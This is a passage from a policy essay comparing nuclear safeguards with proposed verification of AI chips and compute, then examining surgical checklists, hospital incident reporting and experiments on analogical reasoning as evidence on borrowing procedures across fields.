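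Seals and cameras help because they don't depend on weighing anything. If the seal on a container is intact, nobody has to measure the plutonium inside to within a few grams.

Some facilities, such as reactors, don't have this problem because inspectors can count their fuel assemblies. According to the glossary, the balance for material in countable items should be exactly zero, so any other result suggests a mistake or diversion.

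### What Iraq hid

A material balance covers only the material a state has declared. Baker found no known case of a state diverting a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Most states that wanted a bomb avoided the accounting by building secret facilities.

Iraq came closest to succeeding. After its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council discovered that it had nearly built nuclear weapons. It had done some of the work in buildings next to the ones the IAEA had been inspecting. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities while under comprehensive safeguards agreements.

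The IAEA started by using powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples. In 1997 it published the template for a second agreement, the Additional Protocol. States that accept it must report on more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also swab surfaces almost anywhere else in the country to test for traces of uranium or plutonium.

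Inspectors still have to know where to look. Baker examined the four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the IAEA acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had powers granted after the war. The protocol is mostly a way to check other people's suspicions. That is still valuable, because governments that doubt a spy agency may believe the IAEA.

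The protocol is also optional. The IAEA counted 144 states with one in force in June 2025, 28 years after the template appeared. For 2024, it concluded that *all* nuclear material had remained in peaceful use in only 75 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements. For another 61 states that had the protocol, it could draw that conclusion only about declared material.

Baker reports no known major failures where both agreements apply, but the combination has hardly been tested. Iran is the only state that appears to have pursued nuclear weapons while under both, and it denies seeking them. Inspectors found uranium particles at three undeclared sites in Iran, and the government struggled to explain them.

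More recent events in Iran show that inspectors can lose track of even declared material. After attacks on its nuclear facilities in June 2025, Iran let inspectors back into most of the undamaged ones. But the director general of the IAEA told its board in November 2025 that Iran had not yet reported on the damaged facilities or the material in them. The EU said in a statement to the board that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several sites.

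### States chose what they could accept

Röhrlich writes that states adopted the instruments they were willing to agree on, not the most foolproof ones. The comprehensive agreements, which left out secret facilities, are a good example. Baker collects several explanations for the omission. Negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find such facilities, thought most states could not build a complete fuel cycle alone, and had no good detection methods to offer. They also thought governments would never let inspectors go wherever they liked.

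Many details of nuclear verification also came from political bargaining. Major uranium and thorium producers opposed safeguards on mining and ore processing, and the comprehensive agreements exempt mines. Nuclear-armed states volunteered their own civilian power stations for inspection because states without nuclear weapons worried that safeguards would put their industries at a disadvantage. The 2010 arms treaty between the United States and Russia requires the two sides to share missile-test data. According to the chief American negotiator, the data was not needed for verification, but some senators insisted on it.

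A procedure's presence in a treaty therefore shows that states accepted it, but not that it was the best one available. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time and inspectors from an international organisation were used 5% of the time. In treaties with more members, international inspectors were used 47% of the time. The researchers see this as strong historical support for using international inspectors in an AI treaty with many members. It is decent evidence of what states will sign, but it doesn't show which inspectors detect more violations.

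### How chips compare with uranium and plutonium

Nuclear safeguards concentrate on material because it is the hardest part of a bomb to get. Baker proposes concentrating on advanced AI chips for a similar reason, since large training runs need thousands of them and algorithms and data are much harder to track. The table compares the two.

| | Uranium and plutonium | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
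| Supply | Relatively many sources and processing plants | A few manufacturers |
| Detection from outside | Radiation and stray particles | Neither |
| Accounting | Often by measurement, with errors | One at a time, by identity number |
| Forbidden use | Usually requires moving or processing the material | Can happen without moving a chip |
| Amount that matters | Set mainly by physics | Changes as training methods improve |
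| Making more of the product | Each bomb needs more material | Anyone with a trained model's weights can copy them |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that diversion of chips is harder to notice because they don't emit radiation. But chips have an advantage in the third row. They can be counted individually, like fuel assemblies, while plutonium in a tank has to be measured, so measurement error can't explain a gap in the chip accounts.

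Baker's 2023 paper includes a detailed inspection scheme, offered as a demonstration rather than a recommendation. States would declare their advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, giving the location and identity number of each chip. Chips suited to data centres would be allowed only in factories, data centres, warehouses and destruction sites, or in transit between them. As in the audit of exported chips, inspectors would check a random sample of identity numbers. They would also look for undeclared chips, check buildings for hidden rooms and watch old chips being destroyed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would add a record of every transfer along the supply chain.

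A material balance works for chips as it does for plutonium. If a data centre starts with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, ships out 5,000 and has 114,000 left, then 1,000 are missing. An operator who wanted to hide this would probably claim that all 115,000 were still there, so inspectors need a way to test the claim without checking every chip.

Random sampling makes this fairly cheap. If *N* is the number of chips declared and *M* the number missing, Baker's formula for the sample that gives a 90% chance of finding at least one gap is:

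**sample size = log(0.1) ÷ log(1 − *M*/*N*)**

Inspectors need to check about 230 chips if 1% are missing and about 2,300 if 0.1% are missing, so someone has to decide how many missing chips would matter. For plutonium, that threshold is the significant quantity. To make a rough estimate of costs, Baker assumed that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. Even on cautious assumptions, the estimated cost of interrupting data centres was only about three times the cost of IAEA inspections to the nuclear industry, as a share of the world economy.

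Better algorithms can reduce the number of chips needed for a dangerous model, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink much from year to year. A threshold based on the number of chips would therefore need regular revision, and lowering it would increase the number of checks.

A cheat could also spread the losses across many sites. Suppose 100 data centres hold 100,000 chips each, and each loses 100. The total loss is 10,000 chips, enough to matter by Baker's lower figure. An inspector who checked 230 chips at one site would find nothing wrong about four times out of five. If inspectors did this at every site, they would find about 23 missing chips in total. Because one missing chip looks like a clerical error, only someone who saw all the results would notice the pattern. This supports Krawec's view that a chip inventory needs a central body.

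### What a balance of chips would miss

**Undeclared sites.** As in Iraq, inspectors could find the accounts in perfect balance at every declared data centre and still miss a secret one. But chips have few manufacturers, which gives inspectors an advantage they never had with uranium. If they knew how many chips every factory made, any chip that reached a secret site would leave a gap in the accounts. This would work only for chips made after the counting began, because inspectors would have no reliable opening balance for those sold earlier, including any that smugglers have already moved.

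Nuclear accounting gives some evidence of how material is used, because a bomb-maker usually has to remove it from its declared location. An AI developer can train a forbidden model without moving any chips, so an inventory would show none missing whether the chips had trained a medical model or a cyberweapon. Baker acknowledges that nuclear arms control has no obvious precedent for checking what a computer is doing.

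**Copied weights.** Stealing plutonium reduces the owner's stock, but copying a model's weights leaves the original intact and does not change any inventory of chips. Hatz notes that releasing trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine hardware controls.

### Verification research since 2023

Baker concluded in 2023 that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be ones that nuclear arms control had managed. This preparation would include developing ways to inspect chips without revealing secrets. By "managed", Baker means that states adopted a nuclear verification system despite a similar or greater difficulty, and that it worked.

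This is encouraging about each problem separately, but states accepted these burdens in different treaties and for different reasons. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were because each wanted to count the other's missiles. States without nuclear weapons opened their power stations to inspection as part of a separate deal. Neither treaty shows that states would accept all these burdens at once for AI.

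Most later research concentrates on use, the part with no nuclear precedent. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, keep the nuclear distinction between declared and undeclared activity but apply it to computing instead of chips. They describe six layers of evidence:

- security features inside the chips that record what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
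- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

The sensors would allow a material balance for computation. Inspectors would use power readings to estimate how much computing a data centre did, and rerun some of the declared jobs on secure machines to check that the operator had described them truthfully. The declared jobs should then add up to the estimated total. This brings back the difficulty of the plutonium plant, because the total is now a measurement. At a site with a million chips, a 1% error could hide the work of 10,000 chips.

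Baker and colleagues think states could eventually become confident in such checks, but many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them. Until research advances much further, a determined state could probably get around the technical layers. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that chose its staff for loyalty.

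The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) takes a stricter approach. Members would accept continuous monitoring of how declared sites use their chips, and would have to switch the chips off wherever monitoring could not give enough assurance. The draft cites the IAEA's more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors as a precedent. They are a good precedent for watching a building around the clock, but cameras cannot show what the chips are being used to train, even if they prove that nobody opened a rack.

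*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a more modest proposal, in which inspectors would visit randomly chosen chips or racks only to check whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. IAEA inspectors already do something similar when they check their seals, so this part has a precedent, but it would be useful only if someone builds effective remote monitoring.

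Andersson Sundén and colleagues would also rely mainly on remote monitoring, using data on electricity, chip exports and cloud services. An anomaly would automatically trigger an inspection. They argue that states have historically not demanded inspections of a violator backed by a powerful state, so inspections shouldn't depend on any state's willingness to accuse another. Their account of the problem is convincing, but states would have to agree in advance to inspections they could not block, and many have not accepted even the Additional Protocol.

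### Safeguards without the treaty bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states accept inspections in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament, a bargain that has no equivalent in AI. It gives inspectors a right of entry and puts the burden of proof on the state. The IAEA doesn't have to prove that a state has diverted nuclear material. It can report that it was unable to verify that none was diverted, though in practice it usually waits for fairly clear evidence. The treaty sets no penalties, so other governments decide how to respond.

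Before the treaty established this bargain, however, the IAEA was already checking that buyers used some nuclear exports peacefully. A chip audit under American export controls would resemble those early safeguards more than the later system. The buyer would let inspectors in because it wanted the next shipment, so the support factor would be the seller's control of supply. That control weakens if buyers can get good chips elsewhere, and it does not give inspectors access to the seller's own data centres.

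The missing bargain matters most for the United States and China. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires comprehensive safeguards only for states without nuclear weapons, while its nuclear-armed members voluntarily open some civilian plants to inspection. The leading AI powers more closely resemble the nuclear-armed states. A closer precedent for them is the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked what left it, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. Each side accepted inspectors because the other did. In the early 1970s, however, the Soviet Union had refused inspections for fear of spying, so the two countries relied on satellites and other remote methods. Satellites would have more difficulty detecting a secret training run inside a building than a missile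 silo.

Some lessons apply even without a bargain. Any inspector with a list and the right to check it can use the arithmetic of sampling. The warning from Iraq applies to any system that checks only what people declare. Detailed declarations are useful even when they are false, because the details make a lie easier to catch. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiation rooms, but according to the shipping documents, the barite was for filtering acid. An export agency could similarly compare a data centre's chip list with its electricity bills and delivery records.

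Baker's advice to start with a limited system and expand it is harder to apply. Nuclear safeguards did grow that way, but the largest expansion followed the discovery that Iraq had nearly built a bomb, and each state had to consent to it separately. The IAEA made changes much faster when its existing powers allowed them. An AI agreement could therefore let its inspectors adopt new methods without another round of ratification, though the negotiators of the original safeguards worried that states would use flexibility to weaken the system.

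## Does a procedure borrowed from one industry work in another?

Anyone who proposes chip audits, staged releases or confidential incident reports for AI assumes that a procedure from one field can work in another. Hospitals have tested that assumption with two procedures from aviation, the checklist and the incident report. Researchers counted deaths and complications before and after hospitals adopted the checklist. The evidence on incident reporting is thinner, and much of it concerns the reports rather than patient outcomes.

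### What has to be true

In *Evidence-based policy*, Cartwright and Hardie (2012) base the case for copying a policy on three premises: the policy worked in the original setting, it can play the same causal role in the new one, and the support factors it needs are present there. If all three are true, the policy will help at least some people in the new setting, but it could still do more harm than good overall.

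A programme in Tennessee raised reading scores by making classes smaller. California tried the same thing and failed because it lacked two support factors, enough teachers and enough classrooms.

The nutrition project in Bangladesh, which taught mothers how to feed their children better, failed for a different reason. Cartwright reports that in rural Bangladesh men did the shopping, and a mother who lived with her mother-in-law often had little say over meals. Families also tended to give the child the project's food instead of the usual meal, which went to someone else. Many mothers therefore could not act on what they had learned. "Teach the mother" was the wrong description of what had worked in India, and "teach the person who controls the food" might have worked in both places.

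In *Evidence-Based Policy*, a review of the book, Weinberger (2014) points out a difficulty with this advice. Someone who knew only Tamil Nadu could just as well have concluded "teach the person who supervises the child", which is equally general and would have led to a different programme. Only knowledge of Bangladesh could show which conclusion was right. Howard White, who identified the mother-in-law problem, wrote that the explanation came from reading anthropology.

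Missing support factors can also shrink an effect without removing it. In simplified form, Cartwright writes the relationship as:

**outcome = *a* + (*b* × policy) + other causes**

Here *a* is a baseline and *b* is how much the policy contributes, which depends on the support factors. A randomised trial measures the average of *b* among its participants. Suppose a tutoring programme raises test scores by 10 points in schools with a committed head teacher and does nothing elsewhere. If 80% of the schools in a trial have such a head, the average gain in the trial will be 8 points. In a region where only 10% of schools have one, the average gain will be 1 point.

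Falleti and Lynch borrow an example from the sociologist Ray Pawson, in which a spark makes gunpowder explode only if there is enough powder and the air is not too damp. They also raise the worry that, with this way of thinking, someone can look for a missing condition to blame after any failure. They answer that researchers should use theory to specify beforehand which conditions matter.

Cartwright, Munro and Kelters (2025), in *Does this policy work here?*, turn this into a method. For each step between a policy and its intended result, they ask what the step needs, what could stop or weaken it, and what could protect it. In their example, a tax on sugary drinks in Barbados, one step is that higher prices lead people to buy less. If people buy less because of the cost, they have to notice the increase and mind it more than they want the drink. If they buy less because the higher price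 reminds them of health warnings, they have to remember the warnings and care about their health. An earlier step was weaker than planned because manufacturers found cheaper ways to make the drinks and did not need to raise prices as much.

### The checklist in eight hospitals

Pilots work through checklists so they don't have to rely on memory for routine steps. In 2008 the World Health Organization introduced a 19-item checklist for surgery. The team goes through it aloud at three points: before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Among other things, staff confirm who the patient is and where to operate, introduce themselves by name and role, check that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics, and count the sponges and needles.

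Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, four of them in high-income countries. They recorded outcomes for 3,733 patients before introducing the checklist and 3,955 patients afterward. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

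Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local project leader, management support and a full-time data collector. The researchers told each leader where the hospital was falling short, distributed a training video, held a teleconference with the local team and visited the site. Each hospital used the checklist in only one to four operating rooms during the study.

Haynes and colleagues could not say exactly why the results improved. Giving antibiotics at the right time more often probably explains part of the improvement. Of the patients who should have had antibiotics, 56% got them at the right time before the checklist and 83% did afterwards. In one of the poorer hospitals, this figure rose from 30% to 96%, while infections at the site of the operation fell from 20.5% to 3.6% of patients.

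Another hospital's results are harder to explain. Its staff completed all six tracked safety steps for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The teams may have communicated better. They may also have worked more carefully because they knew about the study (the Hawthorne effect). Haynes and colleagues found that an observer in the room made no difference to the results, but staff without an observer presumably still knew that someone was recording what happened to their patients.

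### The checklist in Ontario

The WHO estimated that using the checklist worldwide could prevent at least 500,000 deaths a year, and hospitals in many countries adopted it quickly. Starting in July 2010, the health ministry in Ontario, Canada, required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist.

Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, treated this as a natural experiment. For each hospital, they compared three months of operations before the checklist with three months after it. They left out the three months on either side of its introduction, when staff might have been preparing for the checklist or getting used to it.

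| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Size, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 patients | 109,341 and 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Why hospitals used the checklist | They were pilot sites | The province would publish their figures |
| Preparation | Local leader, training and a visit | Varied, with no compulsory team training |
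| Evidence of use | Staff took all six tracked steps for 34% of patients, then 57% | Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations |
| Data on complications | Trained collectors and clinical teams | Administrative records |

Chance could explain the small fall in deaths in Ontario. No hospital's death rate changed significantly after it introduced the checklist. Six hospitals had significantly fewer complications, and three had significantly more.

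These results rule out an effect as large as the one in the eight hospitals, but not a small one. The 95% confidence interval for the odds of death runs from 20% lower to 3% higher. If the checklist caused the whole fall from 0.71% to 0.65%, it prevented about 60 deaths in three months, which would be a large benefit from a cheap procedure.

### Why the results differ

*Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada: Overpromised or Underdelivered?*, a follow-up article by Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), gives the two main possibilities in its subtitle.

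People who think the checklist underdelivered in Ontario doubt that hospitals there really used it. The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely* reports on an editorial by Dr Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health that makes this argument. A nurse can tick every box while the surgeon isn't paying attention. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became compulsory. The odds of death were 77% lower than before when staff completed the whole checklist, but did not fall when they completed only part of it.

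The Dutch figures seem to show that the checklist works if people use it properly, but the patients with incomplete checklists may have been sicker from the start, because a team rushing to save a dying patient is probably more likely to skip items. Urbach and colleagues think this kind of bias accounts for much of the apparent harm from incomplete checklists.

Training is a more promising explanation. Ontario did not require any formal team training. Apart from the original study, the studies that found a large effect combined the checklist with extensive training or with a broader set of checklists covering the patient's whole stay. Still, 97 of the 101 Ontario hospitals reported using an educational programme or some other special measure. Early adopters, presumably more enthusiastic, also did no better than hospitals that adopted the checklist later.

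One reason to think the checklist was overpromised is that the original study compared patients before and after its introduction, with no control group, so it could not separate the checklist's effect from everything else that changed. Haynes and colleagues replied that a study lasting less than a year leaves little time for other trends to matter. The Ontario study had no control group either, but surgical results generally improve over time, which should have made the checklist look better than it was. The Ontario study also covered nearly every hospital in the province, which matters because a hospital that tries a checklist and sees no improvement may never publish the result. Its weakness is that it relied on administrative records, which can miss complications, though they rarely miss deaths.

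Ontario may also have had less to gain. In the original study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the poorer hospitals and from 0.9% to 0.6% in the richer ones, though the second drop could have been chance. Ontario's hospitals were more like the richer ones, and about 60% of their operations were outpatient. This can't be the full explanation, because complications fell significantly in the richer hospitals too. Even among Ontario's emergency patients, who had plenty of room to improve, deaths fell only from 4.5% to 4.1%, which could also have been chance.

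Later research leaves the question open but gives some support to the idea that poorer hospitals gain more. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviewed 25 studies of the checklist. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that measured them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in four of 18 and rose in one. No study in a developed country found a significant fall in deaths, while three-quarters of those in developing countries did. Most of the studies were of poor quality. Only four had a concurrent control group, and many introduced teamwork training along with the checklist, so it was unclear which of the two had helped.

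If the pattern is real, the surgical checklist would do the most good in developing countries, where it has spread least. Qaiser, Noman and colleagues (2024) say in *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* that its acceptance there is still limited.

The best guess is that the checklist helps a lot where staff often miss basic steps, and a little or not at all where they rarely do. This fits the antibiotics figures, but not the hospital that improved without changing any of the tracked steps.

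The checklist came from aviation, and its best-known success was in the first hospitals that tried it, including one in Toronto. The effect largely disappeared when other hospitals in the same province, doing the same kind of work, adopted it. Either the original result was exaggerated, in which case the first premise was weak, or the pilot hospitals had something that ordinary hospitals lacked. The difference between flying and surgery was not the main problem under either explanation.

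### Incident reports in hospitals

Hospitals also tried to copy aviation's incident reporting system, in which pilots and others send reports to an independent body in return for some protection from punishment. *The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2015) argues that hospitals copied the wrong part of this system.

Patient-safety reformers hoped reporting would work in hospitals as it does in aviation, where the discovery of a faulty orange wire in one aircraft leads every airline with the same type of aircraft to check its own. That response depends on people who investigate the fault and others who get it fixed. Macrae recalls a description of British Airways in 1989, when it had 47 four-drawer filing cabinets full of old investigations. Hospitals had no comparable history of routine investigation, so they concentrated on collecting reports, and in Macrae's view health care copied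 aviation's record-keeping without its investigations.

Several choices by health services made the problem worse. They asked staff to report almost anything that had harmed a patient or could have. About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to England's national system were falls, which hospitals could have counted another way. Airline safety investigators worry about getting so many reports that they miss the important ones. Many hospital staff also had to report to their own managers, who might be responsible for the incident or might punish them for reporting it. At airlines, a separate safety team that answers to the board typically handles reports, and an independent national body investigates the worst accidents.

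Macrae concludes that "we collect too much and do too little." This is an expert's judgement, and Macrae did not measure whether hospitals with better investigations harmed fewer patients. Macrae had also advised the parliamentary inquiry that recommended a national patient-safety investigator for England. Hospitals did carry out some investigations. *The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2016) describes how health systems around the world took root cause analysis, a method for investigating serious incidents, from high-risk industries. But adopting a method doesn't provide investigators who have the time and independence to use it.

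Other researchers think there is more to learn from the reports hospitals already have. *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, came from a team that had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from primary care in England and Wales and developed a way to draw lessons from them. The team agreed with Macrae that simply seeking more reports was a mistake. *Learning from incidents in healthcare* (2016) also describes reporting systems as overwhelmed, but it proposes to concentrate on what local teams learn from their own incidents, so the disagreement is mainly about who should do the learning.

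### Reports, learning and harm

Hospitals' adoption of incident reporting is easy to show. German law requires each hospital to have an internal system, and *An Analysis of the Implementation and Use of (Critical) Incident Reporting Systems* (Hölzing, Meybohm et al., 2024) reports that participation rose from 94.0% in 2017 to 96.6% in 2019.

The number of reports says little about safety, because it depends on two things at once:

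**reports = incidents × share that staff report**

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 incidents in a year and staff report 10% of them, producing 100 reports. The next year it has 800 incidents and staff report 20%, producing 160. The hospital has become safer, but its reports have increased by 60%. If staff later tire of filling in forms, reports can fall even as the hospital becomes more dangerous. The same problem affects comparisons between hospitals. Yet government regulators used incident reports to assess the safety of hospitals in England, as Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) noted in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*

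Learning is harder to measure, and some of the evidence comes from asking staff. *How do healthcare practitioners use incident data to improve patient safety* describes Japanese interviews in which 35 of 61 participants were positive about their reporting system, 10 were positive with reservations and 13 were unsure. One psychiatrist complained that many reports blamed vague causes such as a lack of concentration. Staff may be right that they learned something, but their belief that reporting helps is weak evidence that it does. Macrae suggests a more demanding test. If staff keep reporting the same type of incident, the hospital is learning poorly from the reports, even though its staff are good at making them.

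There is even less evidence about whether reporting prevents harm. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* cites a 2018 study of 11 Massachusetts hospitals in which preventable harm occurred in 7% of stays. *The Rise of Patient Safety-II* says that the same kinds of harm, such as falls and medication errors, recur year after year in many countries. Reporting has therefore not solved the problem, but it may still have helped, since nobody knows how much harm there would have been without it. American hospitals have become safer in some ways, such as lower rates of infections caught in hospital, but several policies could have contributed to that.

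A better test would measure harm separately from the reports, as the study of data-breach laws did by using consumers' complaints of identity theft. Researchers could give some hospitals trained investigators, leave others with only the reporting forms, and check patients' records in both groups for harm.

Nobody knows how many accidents reporting has prevented in aviation, either. Hospitals therefore copied a system that had an excellent reputation but whose effect on accidents had not been measured. Their difficulties may be due to missing support factors, as Macrae argues, but they may also be partly because reporting contributed less to aviation safety than its admirers assumed.

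### Investigators, incentives and authority

In both cases, the form was the easiest part to copy. A ministry can send every hospital a checklist or an online reporting page and then publish the percentage of hospitals that use it. In Ontario and Germany that percentage came close to 100. It would have been much harder to make surgeons listen to nurses, or to find enough investigators.

Investigators matter because a report is only one person's partial account. If a patient gets someone else's medicine, Macrae thinks a one-sentence report of the error is enough. An investigator then has to find out whether the labels looked alike, the ward was short of staff or the computer showed the wrong record. A hospital that asks for longer forms instead of investigating may get more detail, but the person filling them in usually doesn't know the cause.

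Incentives also differ between industries. A pilot who reports an honest mistake may avoid a suspension, but a doctor often has nothing similar to gain. Stewart, Harrison and Lawton (2013), in *Most doctors have negative experiences of reporting incidents*, say that doctors may keep quiet because they fear punishment or lack confidence in reporting. If regulators judge a hospital by its reports, its managers may also prefer some incidents to go unreported, or may encourage reports of trivial ones to show that staff are open about mistakes.

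Whether anything changes after an investigation depends on who has the authority to act. A nurse who discovers that two drugs come in nearly identical packages can warn colleagues on the ward, but cannot make the manufacturer redesign the packages or other hospitals store the drugs apart. In the industries Macrae describes, managers have to account for the improvements they made after an investigation. Authority also matters during an operation. The surgical checklist tells the team to discuss their concerns before the first incision, but this probably helps only if the surgeon will stop when a nurse raises one.

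This explanation is plausible for both procedures, but it has the weakness that Falleti and Lynch warned about: people mostly identified the missing conditions after seeing the disappointing results. A researcher who recommends a borrowed procedure can avoid this by naming the necessary conditions in advance and recording where they are present. In 2010, Ontario could have predicted that the checklist would work only with team training, and recorded which hospitals had trained their teams. If deaths had then fallen just as little in those hospitals as in the others, that would have been strong evidence against the training explanation.

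## How well do comparisons between whole cases predict outcomes?

Nobody can yet check a forecast that AI governance will develop as nuclear governance did, whereas researchers could judge the surgical checklist by counting deaths. But psychologists and forecasting researchers have tested reasoning from past cases on problems with known answers. Their results give some idea of when a past case helps and when it misleads.

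### The general and the tumour

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave students a medical puzzle. A patient has an inoperable stomach tumour. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, while weak rays would harm neither. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once.

Some students first read about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Mines on the roads will explode under a large force but not under a small one, so the general splits the army into small groups that reach the fortress by different roads at the same time. When students had this story in front of them and knew that it might help, 76% solved the puzzle at least in part, compared with 8% of those who had read no story.

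In another experiment, students memorised the general's story along with two irrelevant ones. The solution was found by 92% of those told that one of the stories might contain a hint, but by only 20% of the 15 students told nothing, and perhaps only one of those 15 had noticed the connection. Both groups remembered the story equally well, so the difficulty was seeing that it applied. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the experiment and found that people without a hint did no better than people who had never read the story.

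Reading two stories with the same solution can help people solve a new problem. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, had students compare the general's story with one in which a ring of firefighters throw water on a blaze at once. These students solved the tumour puzzle more often than students who read only one such story. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, tested whether the second story or the act of comparing made the difference. The table shows how many people found the solution without a hint.

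| What people did first | Solved the puzzle without a hint |
|---|---|
| Read two matching stories and described how they were alike | 47% |
| Read two matching stories without comparing them | 16% |
| Compared two matching stories, then spent 30 minutes on an unrelated questionnaire | 11% |
| Compared two matching stories a week earlier | 7% |

About 10% of people would be expected to solve the puzzle without a story, so the benefit of comparing stories had disappeared within half an hour. Each group had only 15 to 35 people. In later experiments, Catrambone and Holyoak got some of the benefit to last a week by using three stories, asking detailed questions about them, and rewording the puzzle to stress what it shared with the stories.

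Comparing probably helps because people have to say what the stories have in common. "Many weak forces arriving together" is a causal mechanism, and people can apply it to a tumour more easily than they can apply a story about roads and mines. Similarly, a researcher who compares nuclear inspections with chemical weapons inspections has to say what makes both work, which someone who studies only one can avoid.

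These experiments tested analogies under more favorable conditions than politics offers, because the experimenters chose a story that they knew would fit. Even so, students who read the story proposed an average of 1.17 other solutions, compared with 2.12 among students who had read nothing. Almost none of them suggested protecting the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, which 28% of the students without a story had suggested. This is some evidence against Hatz's view that the nuclear comparison widens the range of policies people consider. It may widen that range for a researcher who studies many episodes of nuclear history, but a single story with a neat ending seems to narrow it.

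People also transfer bad solutions from one problem to another. In one experiment, students had to solve the general's problem themselves before they saw the medical one. Many proposed sending small groups down a single road one after another, and 42% of these students later suggested spreading the rays out over time, compared with 14% of the others. That would not work, because the healthy tissue would receive as much radiation as the tumour. Gick and Holyoak had asked for every idea, including ones the students later rejected, so some students may have known it would not work.

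### Irrelevant resemblances

People do sometimes think of an old case without a hint. According to Catrambone and Holyoak, earlier research found that this can happen even after several days if the two cases share an obvious surface feature. This suggests that the first precedent to come to mind will often look similar, whether or not it works in a similar way. AI and the atomic bomb share surface features such as famous scientists, rival powers and warnings of catastrophe, so people unsurprisingly think of the bomb.

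The psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether surface features also affect judgement. For *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), he asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate imaginary players. They rated players higher when the description compared the player with a current professional in the same position, although the comparison gave no information about ability. He then asked 42 political science students how to resolve an imaginary international crisis, and irrelevant similarities to past crises changed their recommendations.

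The samples were small, and later research on real events has found weaker effects. Ghilani, Luminet and Klein (2022), in *When History Seems to Repeat Itself*, gave participants a lesson that blamed the Second World War on either the harsh Versailles Treaty of 1919 or the Munich Agreement of 1938, which gave in to Hitler. Participants then read that the United States had been either tough or conciliatory in its nuclear negotiations with Iran, and estimated how Iran would behave over the next five years.

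The lesson seemed to matter in a study of 132 students, mostly Belgian. Those who had read about Versailles were about 20 points more pessimistic, on a scale from −100 to 100, if they thought the United States had been tough, and those who had read about Munich were slightly more pessimistic if they thought it had been conciliatory. But when Ghilani and colleagues repeated the study with 392 British adults, a tough policy made people 6 or 7 points more pessimistic whichever lesson they had read. Across all four of their studies, the average effect was tiny, at 0.08 standard deviations, though it was about 0.24 among people who knew relatively little about the current event.

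So historical lessons probably have the most influence on people who know least about the situation they are applying them to. Many officials who make decisions about AI may be in that position, though nobody has repeated these studies with AI as the subject.

Analogies also help leaders persuade the public. *Learning From Yesterday, Today* (Blair, Lendway and Schwartz, 2024) reports three experiments in which 4,444 Americans were told about a president who justified a foreign policy in different ways. Belief that the president had chosen the best strategy rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points when the justification was a historical analogy. Other reasoned justifications, such as expert advice, worked about as well. These results measure persuasion, and an analogy can persuade people to support a bad policy. The paper cites the historian Ernest May, who found in 1973 that policymakers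 tend to use the first comparison they think of without checking whether it fits.

### Structured analogies

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, two forecasting researchers, designed a procedure to prevent this. Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, describe the steps:

1. Each expert reads a description of the situation and lists as many similar past cases as possible.
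2. The expert rates how similar each case is to the situation.
3. The expert matches the outcome of each case to one of the possible outcomes of the situation.
4. An administrator, who is not one of the experts, derives a forecast from these answers.

The last step matters because experts who make the final forecast themselves can ignore their own list.

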